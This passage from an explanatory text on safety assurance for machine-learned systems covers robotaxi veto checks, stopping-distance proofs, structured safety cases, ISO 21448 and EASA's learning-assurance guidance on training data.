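to stop, plus another 10 metres if it takes half a second to react. A rule that rejects any path without this much clear road depends on only a few numbers: the speed, the delay, the braking power and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers can prove that it works for all their values, much as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft. The colour of the obstacle, the time of day and the clothes of the pedestrian drop out of the calculation.

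They can be ignored only if the measured distance is right. If the cameras and lidar fail to register a child, both the driving software and the veto will treat the road as clear. The combinatorial explosion then affects perception instead of planning. Lidar helps because it can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, but some dangers involve no solid obstacle. A lane closed for roadworks may be empty for the next hundred metres, so a path between the cones can satisfy every rule about stopping distance. To reject that path, the layer would need the learned skill of recognising the closure.

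Waymo's layer is itself partly learned. The company describes it as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so it needs evidence of its own. How much it adds depends on a conditional probability:

rate of unsafe actions = rate of unsafe plans × share of unsafe plans that the check misses

If the driving software makes an unsafe plan once in a million miles and the check misses 1% of such plans, an unsafe action will occur once in 100 million miles. But the 1% must be measured on the unsafe plans that this software makes. If the software and the check are both weak in low sun, the check may catch 99% of unsafe plans in general but almost none of the ones this software makes.

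This division still makes testing easier. If the check catches all of about 300 unsafe plans, testers can conclude under the zero-failure rule that it misses fewer than 1%. They can generate those plans in a simulator instead of waiting for the driving software to produce them over 300 million miles. The result applies to the road only if the simulated mistakes resemble real ones, which is hard to check because a good driving system makes few mistakes.

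A check that vetoes an action also needs a safe alternative. Hard braking is usually right on an empty street, but it can cause a crash on a busy freeway. A check that intervenes too readily may therefore cause more harm than it prevents.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so engineers combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear power and railways used safety cases long before driverless cars did. A much simplified one for a robotaxi might support the claim that it rarely hits pedestrians as follows:

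| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its operating limits | Maps, weather data, trip records | Conditions change during a trip |
| Within those limits, it detects pedestrians | Random tests, covering arrays, searches for failures | An important factor is missing from the tests |
| The veto blocks paths towards a detected person | Proof of the braking rule, tests with unsafe plans | The person was never detected |
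| The company finds and corrects remaining faults | Reports from the road, recalls | Near misses leave no record |

The format makes assumptions visible, so critics can challenge them one at a time. It also lets strong evidence for one claim compensate for weak evidence elsewhere. For example, if engineers can prove that the brakes will stop the car, they have less to demonstrate in road tests.

People writing a safety case can also end up just confirming what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case was badly flawed, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway.

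ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the road standard closest to Yuille and Liu's concern. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazards. Developers have to find the conditions that trigger hazards, then reduce the risk by improving the system or narrowing its operating limits. They must also argue that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low.

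Developers therefore set and justify their own targets for data coverage. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of miles or images, or the share of combinations that tests must include. That is sensible, since the right amount depends on the system and its operating limits. But evidence about unknown scenarios must come largely from random driving, which has all the limits of statistical testing, or from simulations, which contain only what people put into them.

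European aviation guidance deals with training data more directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its approach in a concept paper, whose latest final version is the second issue, from 2024. The paper introduces *learning assurance*, a set of steps for showing that a trained system will do its job. In an early description quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that training on "sampled data sets can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". Yuille and Liu raised the same question about training.

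The guidance uses two tests for a dataset. A dataset is *complete* if it sufficiently covers the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, and *representative* if its important characteristics are distributed as they will be in use. The applicant defines those conditions and says how much coverage is sufficient. Completeness requires examples of rare conditions even if they hardly affect the average, while representativeness makes the average meaningful. One dataset may be unable to satisfy both tests, because adding thousands of rare cases changes the proportions.

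From 2022 to 2024, a research project for EASA looked for practical ways to meet the agency's objectives, starting with data completeness and representativeness. It had about €1.5 million of European funding. In a 2026 summary for other aviation authorities, EASA still describes the requirement in general terms, as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

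None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent.

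Both tests depend on the list of conditions the applicant writes. The chest X-rays from two hospital systems could have passed as complete if the list had named age, sex and the stages of pneumonia but not the hospital.
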